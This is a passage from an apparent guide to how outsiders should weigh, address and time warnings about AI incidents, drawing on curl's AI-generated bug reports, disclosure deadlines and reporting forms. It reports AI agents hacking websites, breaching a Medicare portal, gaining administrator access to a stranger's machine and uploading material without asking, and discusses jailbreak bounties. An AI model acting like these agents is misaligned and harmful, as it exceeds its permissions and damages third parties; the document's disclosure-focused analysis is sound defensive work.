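Outsiders can easily overlook the work that a report makes for its recipients. Stenberg (2025) is the lead developer of curl, a free program for transferring data that has billions of installations. In July 2025 he reported in *Death by a thousand slops* that about 20% of that year's security reports to curl were "AI slop", meaning fluent text about problems that did not exist. Only about 5% of all the reports described a genuine vulnerability.

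Three or four people worked on each report for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Only one report in 20 identified a genuine vulnerability, so the team spent between 30 and 240 hours for each one it found. Some of the team's seven members had only about three hours a week for curl.

Stenberg tried several remedies. According to LWN, a news site about free software, he required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. Curl stopped paying for reports at the start of February 2026.

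The quality of reports then rose sharply. By April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), 15–16% of reports described real vulnerabilities and slop was no longer a problem, but reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Ending the payments may have improved the quality, but better AI models are probably the larger cause, because people from more than 20 other software projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend.

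Accurate reports still take time to read. In October curl received about 10 new reports a day for several days, and every recent one had involved AI in some way. Stenberg rejected the suggestion to ignore them. In *ignore the slop* (2026) he called the reports "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy", and said that ignoring real flaws would leave users vulnerable. Since October 26 the project has asked people to submit low- and medium-severity reports in public, where more volunteers can help. Stenberg acknowledged in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that this gives attackers a little more time to exploit minor flaws, but he saw no way to avoid it.

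The main remaining mistake is exaggeration. In November a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The maintainers confirmed five, as Stenberg reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one report was backwards, since its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Only 11% of the claims were correct, but 91% would have been if the email had called the findings bugs, and the maintainers could have decided for themselves which ones mattered.

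Stenberg reported another 25 findings from the service in his weekly email of December 5, all of low severity. The team had put them off until after its next release, for which it already had 19 vulnerabilities to document.

The comparison fits some recipients of AI incident reports better than others. A large AI company can hire people to read reports, and it profits from the systems that make them necessary. The teacher who runs a chemistry wiki has no such staff and is more like a curl volunteer. Even a true report takes its recipient's time, which the outsider should subtract from B. If the incident is minor and long past, the result may be negative.

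The curl maintainers can also test most claims, since they have the code and often a program that triggers the fault. The owner of a small website who hears that agents "may have" visited could spend days searching logs without finding out whether they did. A warning that gives an exact time and address can save most of that work.

### What followed the September 2026 disclosures

A true warning can do more than its author expects because it gives other people a reason to look. The report on DSEWiki led to an admission from OpenAI and prompted volunteers to search for more sites. Smalley (2026) reported in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that news of attacks on Australian and US government sites led the forensics company Asymmetric Security to begin its own investigation later in September. Within days, Asymmetric said that agents had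 accessed data from 55 targeted websites, including those of the Mayo Clinic and the International Energy Agency, though most of that data was public.

Canada began a review. ABC News reported that OpenAI found its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, but found no evidence of a compromise. The next day, OpenAI announced a pause in training.

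Outsiders did not cause all of this. OpenAI had begun a wider review after the Hugging Face hack in July, and might have found and announced some of these incidents anyway. It told Australia about the Medicare breach on September 10, six days after the DSEWiki report. Publicity may have hurried that decision, but the timing alone isn't proof. There is better evidence that publicity led to the further searches, because Asymmetric gave its reason for starting and the volunteers were using the published data.

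The company's review priorities also left cases where a warning from outsiders could help. *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that OpenAI told ITPro it was reviewing incidents according to their effect on others, and was also examining less severe, "spam-like" activity. A company might reasonably leave a few odd edits on a teacher's wiki until last, but the teacher would want to know about them at once.

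Even a company with complete records can miss something serious. Anthropic's review of its test runs missed a fourth incident, in which a model had gained administrator access to a stranger's machine. The company had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, and found the ones it had missed in August while preparing material for METR. The discovery came from work for invited evaluators rather than from outsiders, but it still weakens the argument that an outsider can safely stay silent because the company must already know.

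Timing also mattered because some of the activity may not have stopped. OpenAI announced stricter controls on August 18, but Transluce found similar activity that may have lasted until September 20. Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, described the latest activity as apparent failed attempts to break into a cryptocurrency exchange. A warning could still prevent harm if the agents were OpenAI's, since the company had not yet contained them, and another operator would need the warning even more if the agents were theirs.

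These disclosures are famous because they were largely right, so they are no more representative than the false alarms. But they suggest that an outsider who counts only the harm a warning directly prevents will set B too low, because B should also include other people's discoveries.

### When users were right that Claude had got worse

In August 2025, users began complaining that answers from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had got worse. A single complaint like this is weak evidence, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and someone who has had two bad ones may start to notice every flaw. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the problem at first looked like normal variation.

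The users were right. One bug had reduced the quality of a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from August 5 to September 4, and became worse from August 29. Another affected Sonnet 4 and a smaller model, Haiku 3.5, from August 26 to September 5. On September 12, Anthropic added an older model, Opus 3, to its list of affected models on the status page *Model output quality* (2025), so its first account had been incomplete. It eventually identified three bugs in the systems that run its models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the company admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems.

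Some users also claimed to know why the answers were worse. *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a user's blog post, suggested that the company might have deliberately lowered quality to manage demand and then lied about it. Willison (2025) noted in *Anthropic status* that Anthropic denied this. Only the company could check its intentions, but the bugs explain what users saw without any such plan, and the post's only evidence was the timing of new usage limits.

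The complaint about quality was worth making even if it had a low probability of being right, because the harm was continuing and a false report would have taken Anthropic some hours to investigate. The accusation of lying needed far better evidence, because it could do more damage and would not have helped anyone find the bugs sooner. A user could have made the complaint without the accusation by sending a few dated examples and saying which model had produced them.

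### Can an outsider estimate these numbers?

One objection to the formula is that an outsider doesn't know any of its three quantities. The probability is partly a guess. The benefit depends on whether the harm is continuing, which perhaps only the operator knows, and the damage from a mistaken warning falls mostly on other people. A threshold of 67% may therefore be no more reliable than a hunch, even though it looks scientific.

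Rough ranges are often enough, however, because only the ratio of B to C matters. Suppose an outsider estimates that B is between three and 20 times C, and that the claim is between 40% and 70% likely to be true. The threshold is then between about 5% and 25%. Even the lowest estimate of the claim's likelihood is above that, so narrowing the ranges would not change the decision. If B might be anywhere from half of C to twice C, the threshold is between 33% and 67%, which overlaps with the claim's likelihood and leaves the decision unclear. The outsider then has good reason to keep checking or to publish a weaker claim.

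The decision to stay silent depends on the same unknown quantities. Someone who thinks a claim is 40% likely to be true and says nothing is acting as if a false alarm would do more than two-thirds as much harm as a true warning would do good. That may be right, but the person should be able to explain why.

Biased estimates are a bigger problem than vague ones. An outsider who has spent weeks on an investigation will tend to overrate p, and may get attention and credit from a warning while the accused company and the website owners bear most of C. Fear of a lawsuit can instead keep a useful warning private. One safeguard is to repeat the calculation with half the probability and twice the cost. In the clinic example, p falls to 20% and C rises to $20,000. The threshold for the continuing theft rises to 18%, so the warning still narrowly passes.

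It also helps to ask someone who will get no credit for the discovery to estimate p and C before hearing the outsider's figures. A website owner usually knows better than the outsider what a day offline would cost, and a specialist in language models may know of innocent explanations that the outsider has missed. If their figures would reverse the decision, the outsider should find out why the estimates differ before publishing.

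## Whom to tell first

An outsider who decides to warn somebody should usually write to the affected party first and then to the suspected developer, often within a day. Depending on the case, a coordinator, a regulator, the police and other developers may also need to know. The order changes mainly when somebody is in danger or only the operator can stop the harm.

### The affected party

The owner of a website that agents have visited can block the traffic, cancel a leaked passcode and copy the server logs before the server deletes them, all without knowing whose agents visited. The owner can also say whether they had asked anyone to test the site. One phone call asking a similar question would have cleared up the Illinois pump failure. The outsider doesn't have to accuse anybody, so a mistaken message does little damage beyond wasting the owner's time.

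It is risky to assume that the developer will pass the news on. OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach at least 29 days before it told the Australian agency responsible. In late September its spokesperson said the company was notifying organisations when it identified potential effects on their systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026). That helps only the organisations OpenAI's review has found, not sites that another company's agents visited.

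The developer may not know about the incident. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion into its systems, but OpenAI reportedly did not notice its agent carrying out the days-long hack (Axios, *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, 2026).

Even once the evidence is safe, the affected party can be hard to reach. Site owners receive a lot of fraudulent email about supposed security problems, so a plain message with no attachments is more likely to get an answer. Some sites list a security contact in security.txt. If a site doesn't, its hosting company can often forward a message.

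Sometimes there are too many affected parties to reach at once. Besides the two attempted hacks, Cable and colleagues found agents using aggressive tactics short of hacking on websites of the White House, several federal departments and agencies in five US states. In a case like this, it makes sense to start with the sites that agents tried to hack.

### The suspected developer

A developer that is given a time and an address can check them against its own logs, say whether its agents were responsible, and stop them. If agents are still active on many sites, the outsider should write to the developer and the affected parties on the same day. A user who gets a dangerous answer in a private conversation may have no affected party to warn, so the developer is the natural one to tell first.

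In other cases, telling the developer first can lead to lost evidence even if everyone there behaves well. An engineer who reads the report may fix the flaw or end the test, after which nobody outside can observe the behaviour again. That happened with the speech-to-text bug that requilence took for a leak. The website's logs also keep expiring while its owner doesn't know to save them. The developer's records may expire too, so the message to the developer should follow the one to the affected party within a day or two and ask the developer to preserve everything from the relevant hours.

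An outsider can also sign away the right to tell others what they found. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the programmes in which OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under Anthropic's terms, they may not disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent". Under OpenAI's terms, "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA". It is unclear whether a participant may even tell a second company that its model has the same weakness.

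The terms of a bounty programme bind only people who accept them. Somebody who found strange requests in a web archive has no reason to join the programme and can write to a published security address instead. They should still read the terms of any web form before submitting it.

Anthropic also runs a more open programme, for jailbreaks that get its Claude Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies about it, and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why this programme is more open, because the US government had reportedly suspended access to the model over its cyber abilities.

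Outside such programmes, a report may get no answer. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address with evidence that a jailbreak had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. He and Gleave suggest that companies may avoid acknowledging reports because a record that they knew of a risk could help someone who later sues them. That is plausible, but overworked staff could also explain the silence. Someone reporting a single past event will probably get even less attention, because they may not be able to reproduce it, whereas a researcher can usually demonstrate a jailbreak again.

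The outsider may not know which developer to ask. OODA Loop's *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* reports that, after OpenAI admitted its role, Hugging Face's chief executive said the company had suspected a leading AI lab because the agent was so sophisticated. An outsider with a suspicion that broad can avoid accusing anyone by sending every likely developer the same details (the time, target and addresses) and asking whether the traffic was theirs. A "no" is weak evidence unless the company explains what it searched.

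### Coordinators, police and other developers

CERT/CC has accepted reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988. It arranges fixes among the affected companies and agrees with them on a period of secrecy, after which the details become public. As Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, this means no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely. A coordinator like CERT/CC can also help a finder who wants to stay anonymous. It is less useful to someone who has noticed an odd event but hasn't found a vulnerability. If someone reports that an unknown agent edited a wiki, for example, CERT/CC has no product to get fixed and no maker to contact. For an attack on a government website, the national cyber security centre is a better choice.

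Outsiders should tell the police first if someone's life is in immediate danger, and early if a theft is in progress. The police can get a court order for records that a company would refuse to give an outsider, but they are unlikely to do much about a failed attack from months ago. An outsider who goes to the police should describe what they saw and let investigators decide whether it was a crime and who committed it.

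Other developers may need to hear about the incident, because models built in similar ways often have the same flaws, but they can usually wait until the affected party is safe. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI companies share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have signed an agreement to exchange such information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but an outsider can't see how much they use it. A first message to another developer needs only a short description of the behaviour. Sending several companies a working method for reproducing it increases the number of people who could misuse that method.

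### What the reporting forms assume

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 authors led by Shayne Longpre of MIT, proposed a standard way to report AI flaws. Longpre and Appel summarise the proposal in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. A reporter would fill in a standard form with the system, the time, a description of the flaw, how to reproduce it and which policies it violates. For flaws in a model's answers, the report should also give statistics on how often bad answers appear. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would send the report to everyone who might need to act, including developers, companies that host models, app makers and government agencies. It would also set the publication date and handle requests for more time. Longpre and his co-authors also asked developers to offer safe harbours and to pay for reports of flaws that aren't security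 holes.

Longpre complained that people either emailed flaws to a company and heard nothing more, or shamed the company on social media. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), the team planned a prototype website and was discussing a trial of the centre with partners. The website became FLARE-AI, released in July 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still calling for an independent clearinghouse that August, so the centre was apparently not yet running.

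To design FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many AI researchers did not know that they could report flaws to OpenAI or Anthropic, and even fewer knew about coordinators. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, and nine allow public disclosure. The forms range from 7 fields for OpenAI's bug bounty to 53 for one run by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government.

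A system counted as allowing public disclosure may still restrict it. The survey includes OpenAI's bug bounty among the nine systems that allow public disclosure, but requilence avoided the program in May 2025 because its terms forbade publication even after a fix. OpenAI may have changed the terms by the time the researchers looked, or the researchers may have counted systems that allow disclosure only with the company's permission.

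Four of the 12 systems accept reports only about one company's products, so they don't suit someone who can't tell whose agent was involved. Of the other eight, one focuses on vulnerabilities and hazards, and another accepts incidents only if someone has already reported them. The table shows the remaining six.

| System | What it accepts | Anonymous reports | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | Yes | 13 |
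| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Security incidents | No | 18–20 |
| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents | No | 15 |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities | Yes | 7 |
| AIAAIC, an independent incident repository | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities | No | 9 |
| OECD | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities | No | 7 |

Only the AI Incident Database accepts anonymous reports of incidents involving any company's system. A report there records the event but can't stop an agent or secure a website, so it doesn't replace a message to the affected party.

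FLARE-AI tries to replace many forms with one. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be illegal, even as evidence, so a "yes" to the last question stops the normal process and brings up guidance on which authorities to contact. The other answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are required, though a thorough report can have up to 30.

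The reporter can download the finished report and send it themselves, or have FLARE-AI send it to any of dozens of developers, coordinators, agencies and databases. By default, the system keeps no copy. Its design is sensible, but nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

The 2025 template is a poor fit for someone who saw an event but cannot reproduce it. A person with one set of archived requests can't name the system, explain how to reproduce the event or calculate how often it happens. They can fill in the time, the description and the policy that the agent seems to have violated. Instead of steps to reproduce the behaviour, they could give information for verifying it, such as the archive link, the file's hash and the search that found it.

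FLARE-AI fits better because it accepts incidents as well as flaws. Testers complained that some questions had no "unknown" option, and its designers fixed this. But those testers were security researchers reporting flaws they had found themselves, so we can learn little from the tests about how well the form works for a librarian with a strange log. When a report names a model, the system adds that model's developer to the distribution list, so a wrong guess could send an accusation to the wrong company. An outsider who isn't sure which model was involved should choose "unknown" and put any suspicion in the description, with the reasons for it. They also have to contact the affected website themselves, because FLARE-AI's recipients are organisations that deal with AI and security.

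The proposed centre would help this person more than any form could, because it could ask several developers to search their logs for the same hour without publicly accusing one of them. That would work only if the developers agreed to answer.

### Official routes in December 2026

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to accept reports of a "critical safety incident" from members of the public as well as developers. A report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it was associated with a developer's internal use of the model. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to the reporting portal and says reports will be kept confidential. California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page directs incident reports to the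 same portal, though the department collects comments on the law through a separate form.

The definition is much narrower than the name suggests. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
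- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and outsiders can rarely check that figure.

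Most of the incidents that outsiders found in 2026 would not qualify. Nobody died when agents edited a German wiki or attacked a search page in Canada. Some incidents might qualify because an agent deceived its developer, but the evidence would be in the developer's own logs. Outsiders can also rarely tell whether a company was using the model internally.

The law also treats developers and the public differently. Developers must report within 15 days of discovering an incident, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office "shall" review their reports, but it only "may" review reports from the public. The portal is still worth using if people have been hurt, but an outsider shouldn't count on anyone acting on the report. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests, which protects the reporter but also prevents other people from learning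 of the incident that way.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning those used in areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices, to report serious incidents to a national authority, normally within 15 days. It provides no reporting form for outsiders. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the article's start date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, in most cases to December 2027. Article 73 has little practical effect until those rules apply, so anyone relying on it should check the dates in the current consolidated text.

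Two other articles matter more to an outsider who has seen a general-purpose agent misbehave. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a national authority if they have grounds to believe that somebody has infringed the Act. A strange event alone may not give them those grounds.

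In the United States, CISA accepts reports of security incidents whether or not an AI was involved, but its form is among the longest in the survey. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours. As with Article 73, that duty falls on the company. So for most outsiders, the official routes can supplement the first message but not replace it.

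### Transluce's notices to two governments

Transluce found the attempt on the US Department of Education more than three months after it happened, so there was time to write to the department before publishing. Cable and colleagues wrote to it on Friday, September 25, five days before their report came out. A New York Times story dated the same day included the department's reply. By Saturday, Associated Press' *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026) had also covered the attempt. OpenAI made its own announcement about US government websites that Friday, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026), so reporters were already interested in the subject.

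A private notice can become news within hours. An outsider should save the evidence and decide what they are prepared to say in public before sending the first message, even if they don't plan to publish for a week.

Transluce told the Canadian government on Monday, September 28. *"No indication" AI agents breached government systems following attack attempt* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the notice went to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The centre issued a public statement on Tuesday, a day before Transluce published. Its parent agency added that government websites routinely receive such requests, and that this "does not, on its own, indicate a successful cyber incident".

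Details matter because the few requests that carried attacks would be hard to pick out from the usual hostile traffic on a busy government site. The agents had also worked through the Portuguese web archive, so the Canadian logs would probably show the archive's address instead of the agents' own.

Even a small mistake can spoil a search. Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026) gives the date of the first attempt as May 8, but Transluce and The Canadian Press give May 28. A technician who checked the logs for May 8 might reasonably have concluded that the whole report was wrong.

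Transluce's order of disclosure worked well. Both governments could check their systems before the public read the findings, and the report included the US department's reply. Transluce could also warn Canada without first determining who ran the agents.

### A first message

The first message should let a busy stranger check the claim quickly. It should give exact times, separate what the sender saw from what they suspect, and ask for the logs. It doesn't need to name a company. This example, from a researcher to a library, is invented:

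> I research AI agents and have no connection with your library. A public web archive recorded 40 requests to your catalogue search between 14:02 and 14:09 UTC on December 1, 2026. Three contained text that could test for a security hole. I have not tested your site. An AI agent may have sent the requests, but I don't know which one, who ran it or whether it got any further. Could you please copy your server logs for that day now, before they expire? The logs may show the archive's address instead of the sender's. Did you authorise any testing? I can send you the saved records. I have told nobody else, and I will write to you again before I publish anything. My phone number is below.

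## How long to wait before going public

Security researchers have usually waited 45 or 90 days before publishing a flaw, so that the product's maker can repair it before attackers discover it. That is too long for most AI incidents that outsiders find, because an incident has already happened and often leaves nothing to repair. A few working days are usually enough once the affected party has heard about the incident, though some details should stay private for longer.

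### Where 45 and 90 days came from

In the 1990s, people who reported security holes privately often got no answer, and the holes stayed open for months. Some of them turned to full disclosure, which meant posting everything about a flaw on a mailing list such as Bugtraq, whether or not a fix existed. They argued that criminals might already know about the flaw, that users needed to know about it to protect themselves, and that embarrassment made companies fix flaws faster. Their opponents replied that many people learned attacks from the posts that they could never have worked out alone.

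On October 3, 2000, CERT/CC told Bugtraq's readers that it would compromise by publishing vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, with or without a patch (CERT/CC, 2000). Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, objected in Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days". He also thought CERT/CC could hardly satisfy both sides.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day deadline. CERT/CC explains that a shorter one wouldn't help, because large companies already find 45 days hard to meet. Keeping quiet until a fix exists is no better, because frustrated finders then publish flaws themselves to force the maker to act. CERT/CC shortens the period if attackers are already using the flaw, and lengthens it if the fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system.

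Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security holes in widely used software, chose to wait 90 days before going public. For more than a decade before that, its researchers had let software makers set the date. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019). From 2015 until November 2026, the team allowed 14 extra days only if the maker committed to releasing a fix within them. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days.

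In 2021 Project Zero added 30 days for users to install a fix before it published the details. If a maker released a fix on day 60, the details came out on day 90, and if it released one on day 80, they came out on day 110. If there was no fix by day 90 and none on the way, Project Zero published the details that day.

A fix can take a long time to reach users after it is written. A chip company may repair its driver, but the phone makers that use the chip may take months to pass the repair on. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced that Project Zero would try to shorten this gap by saying publicly, within about a week of each report, that the report existed. The notice names the maker and the product and gives the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis called it "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*,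 the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) said he had "mixed feelings" about the change. Project Zero was still publishing these notices on November 3, 2026, when its *Reporting Transparency* page listed several reports that Apple had received four days earlier, with deadlines in January.

Outsiders can announce an incident before releasing its details, as Project Zero does with software flaws, but their early notice should describe the activity without naming a company. Project Zero always knows whose product has the flaw, while someone who finds traces of an unknown agent may not know whose it is.

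### Whether a deadline speeds up the repair

In the best-known study of this question, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) compared how quickly software makers patched flaws that were public and flaws that were still private. They used records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus. They estimated that disclosure made a maker 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Makers also patched severe flaws faster, and were slower with flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. The study later appeared in *Information Systems Research* as *An empirical analysis of software vendors' Patch release behavior* (2010).

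The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software research, plotted the researchers' raw data from 2001 to 2003 on how long flaws stayed unpatched. The curves did not support the popular belief that publicity speeds up repairs. One possible reason is that finders kept the worst flaws private and makers repaired those first, which would make private reporting look faster than it was. A statistical model can correct for severity, but only as well as the records measure it. The estimate of 29 days is therefore useful evidence that publicity puts pressure on makers, but not a precise figure for today's companies.

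A later study seems to contradict it. According to a press release on TMCnet (2020), Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute analysed 473 vulnerabilities that attackers had used, and found that publishing attack code before a patch existed did not make companies hurry. But releasing a working attack is different from announcing a flaw, and flaws that attackers have used are not typical. Kenna also sells tools for managing vulnerabilities. Still, the finding gives outsiders another reason to leave out details that would help someone repeat an attack, since publishing them may increase the danger without making companies act faster.

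Project Zero's figures suggest that makers work towards a date. Between February 2015 and July 2025, they fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days. They missed the deadline for the other 298, but fixed 238 of those within the next 14 days. One maker's response time improved by 40% over seven years. However, there is no comparison group, and companies may treat a report from Google as urgent. An outsider without Google's standing, such as a librarian, would probably get less attention.

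A deadline also works only if someone feels bound by it. The researcher requilence mistakenly reported a data leak to OpenAI, which replied only after requilence published the report on day 47. This fits the idea that publicity gets attention. If nobody knows who ran an agent, there is no one to send a private deadline to, and a public notice may be the only way to reach the operator.

### How AI shortened the periods in 2026

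Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, helps maintain the programming language OCaml. In August 2026 he reported that a website was receiving requests that tested for a security flaw about ten minutes after the fix went up for discussion. Willison (2026) wrote that automated systems seemed to be monitoring public code. Madhavapeddy also found that his AI agents could find the flaw when he told them only roughly what it was about. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, concluded that a rumour of a flaw is now enough to find it.

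That weakens Willis's argument for early announcements, although a product name alone reveals less than the kind of hint Madhavapeddy gave his agents. An outsider who writes that an agent "got into a small library through its catalogue software" may already have revealed too much if the vulnerability hasn't been fixed.

Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* on November 13 that Project Zero had dropped both the additional 30 days and the 14-day extension. It now publishes 90 days after each report, and will cut this to 60 days on February 2, 2027 and to 30 days on January 3, 2028. Attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so keeping the details private after a patch gives users a false sense of secrecy. The team also finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and no longer has time to negotiate over each one.

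Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's own disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for severe flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. The limit stays at seven days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. If a maker doesn't respond, Anthropic will aim to involve a coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Its main argument is that if one model can find a flaw, somebody else running another model is increasingly likely to find it too.

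How long a finder can reasonably wait depends on how likely attackers are to discover the same flaw independently. To use invented numbers, if attackers have a 0.1% chance of finding it each day, they have about a 9% chance over 90 days, so waiting that long is reasonable. If AI raises the daily chance to 1%, the chance is about 60% over 90 days and 26% over just 30. A long silence would then mostly keep the flaw from people who could defend themselves.

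The two policies differ on severity. Anthropic gives makers less time for worse flaws. Silvanovich argues that severity shouldn't affect the date, because it changes how much damage a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. Severity increases the harm from waiting, but also the harm from publishing before a fix exists, so it makes a wrong choice more harmful without clearly favouring a shorter or longer period.

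Repairs have not kept up with discovery. By November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Many of the reports may have been recent, but volunteers can't fix thousands of flaws within a 30-day deadline. Vendors also warned Project Zero that strict limits could push them to fix the flaws it reported before more serious ones, or to stop trying to meet the deadline. The team is therefore shortening the period in steps.

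Finders also miss their own deadlines. Anthropic admitted that some severe flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier were still unpublished, and gave the software's maintainers another 30 days. OpenAI avoids this problem by not setting a date. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws the company finds in other people's software, states, "We do not commit to strict publication timelines". OpenAI reserves the right to publish without the maker's consent if the maker is unreachable, unresponsive or unlikely to act. An outsider who has reported an incident to OpenAI could fairly ask for the same right.

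### Which reasons apply to an AI incident

The clearest reason to wait is that someone is still at risk. If an outsider names a public page where agents found a working passcode, other people may use the passcode before its owner cancels it. Cancelling a passcode is quick, so this usually justifies waiting only hours or days. A flaw in a website's software may take weeks to fix, and the owner of a small site may depend on someone else to write the patch.

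Details can also help attackers when the flaw is in the model. Barton-Cooper's jailbreak of xAI's model produced guidance on a chemical weapon, and anyone who knew the method might have repeated it. The method should stay private until it stops working, or permanently if it might work on other models. A researcher can still report that a model's safeguards failed on chemical weapons without revealing how.

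Neither reason applied to the attempts on Library and Archives Canada. They had apparently failed, and the public traces showed no hole in the archive's software that needed a patch. Transluce's two days of notice were still useful because the government could check its systems before reporters called.

An outsider who promises to wait for a repair might never publish if the problem is a model's general behaviour, as with the false tip in Philadelphia. Nobody can say exactly when retraining has solved such a problem.

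A long wait is harder to defend while the harm continues. The closest precedent in software is the seven-day limit for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Even seven days is too long if the people at risk can protect themselves and only a public notice can reach them.

When traces of an incident may soon disappear, an outsider has a reason to tell website owners quickly, but not always a reason to publish quickly. A private message is enough if the outsider knows which sites have the logs. In the DSEWiki case, nobody knew how many other sites the agents had used, and with a 90-day wait, many servers could have deleted their records before volunteers started looking.

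### How long the developers took

Companies have followed different timetables for their own incidents. OpenAI said it had treated the DSEWiki episode as misalignment (a model behaving in ways its developer did not intend) and the Hugging Face hack as a security incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI had already signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after becoming aware of it, and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Those reports go to authorities, not the public, and a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't clearly fit either category.

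OpenAI published its own disclosure rules on September 16, 12 days after the DSEWiki report came out. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes them. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally including those that involve third parties, go on a slower track. OpenAI may issue a notice before an investigation ends, but legal or security obligations can delay the details.

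These are short targets, and OpenAI says it favours openness even when it isn't sure that an incident matters. But the company decides what qualifies and which track a case takes. An employee who disagrees can appeal to senior leadership, but that doesn't help outsiders such as website owners. The incidents that outsiders notice nearly always involve third parties, so most would probably go on the track without a six- or 12-day target.

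An incident can also be old before anybody flags it. The six incidents that OpenAI released with the rules include models uploading material to public file-sharing sites in October and January without asking the user. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six as behaviour the company had observed in the previous six months. If the dates and that description are both right, OpenAI noticed the October upload in March at the earliest, and the public heard about it 11 months after it happened.

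The Medicare breach in Australia took more than three months to become public. An agent broke into the portal on June 19. It reached non-public information and gained the ability to write to file servers, as Nolan reported. The delay had three parts:

- OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, 54 days after it happened.
- OpenAI told the Australian agency on September 10, another 29 days later.
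- The prime minister announced it about two weeks after that.

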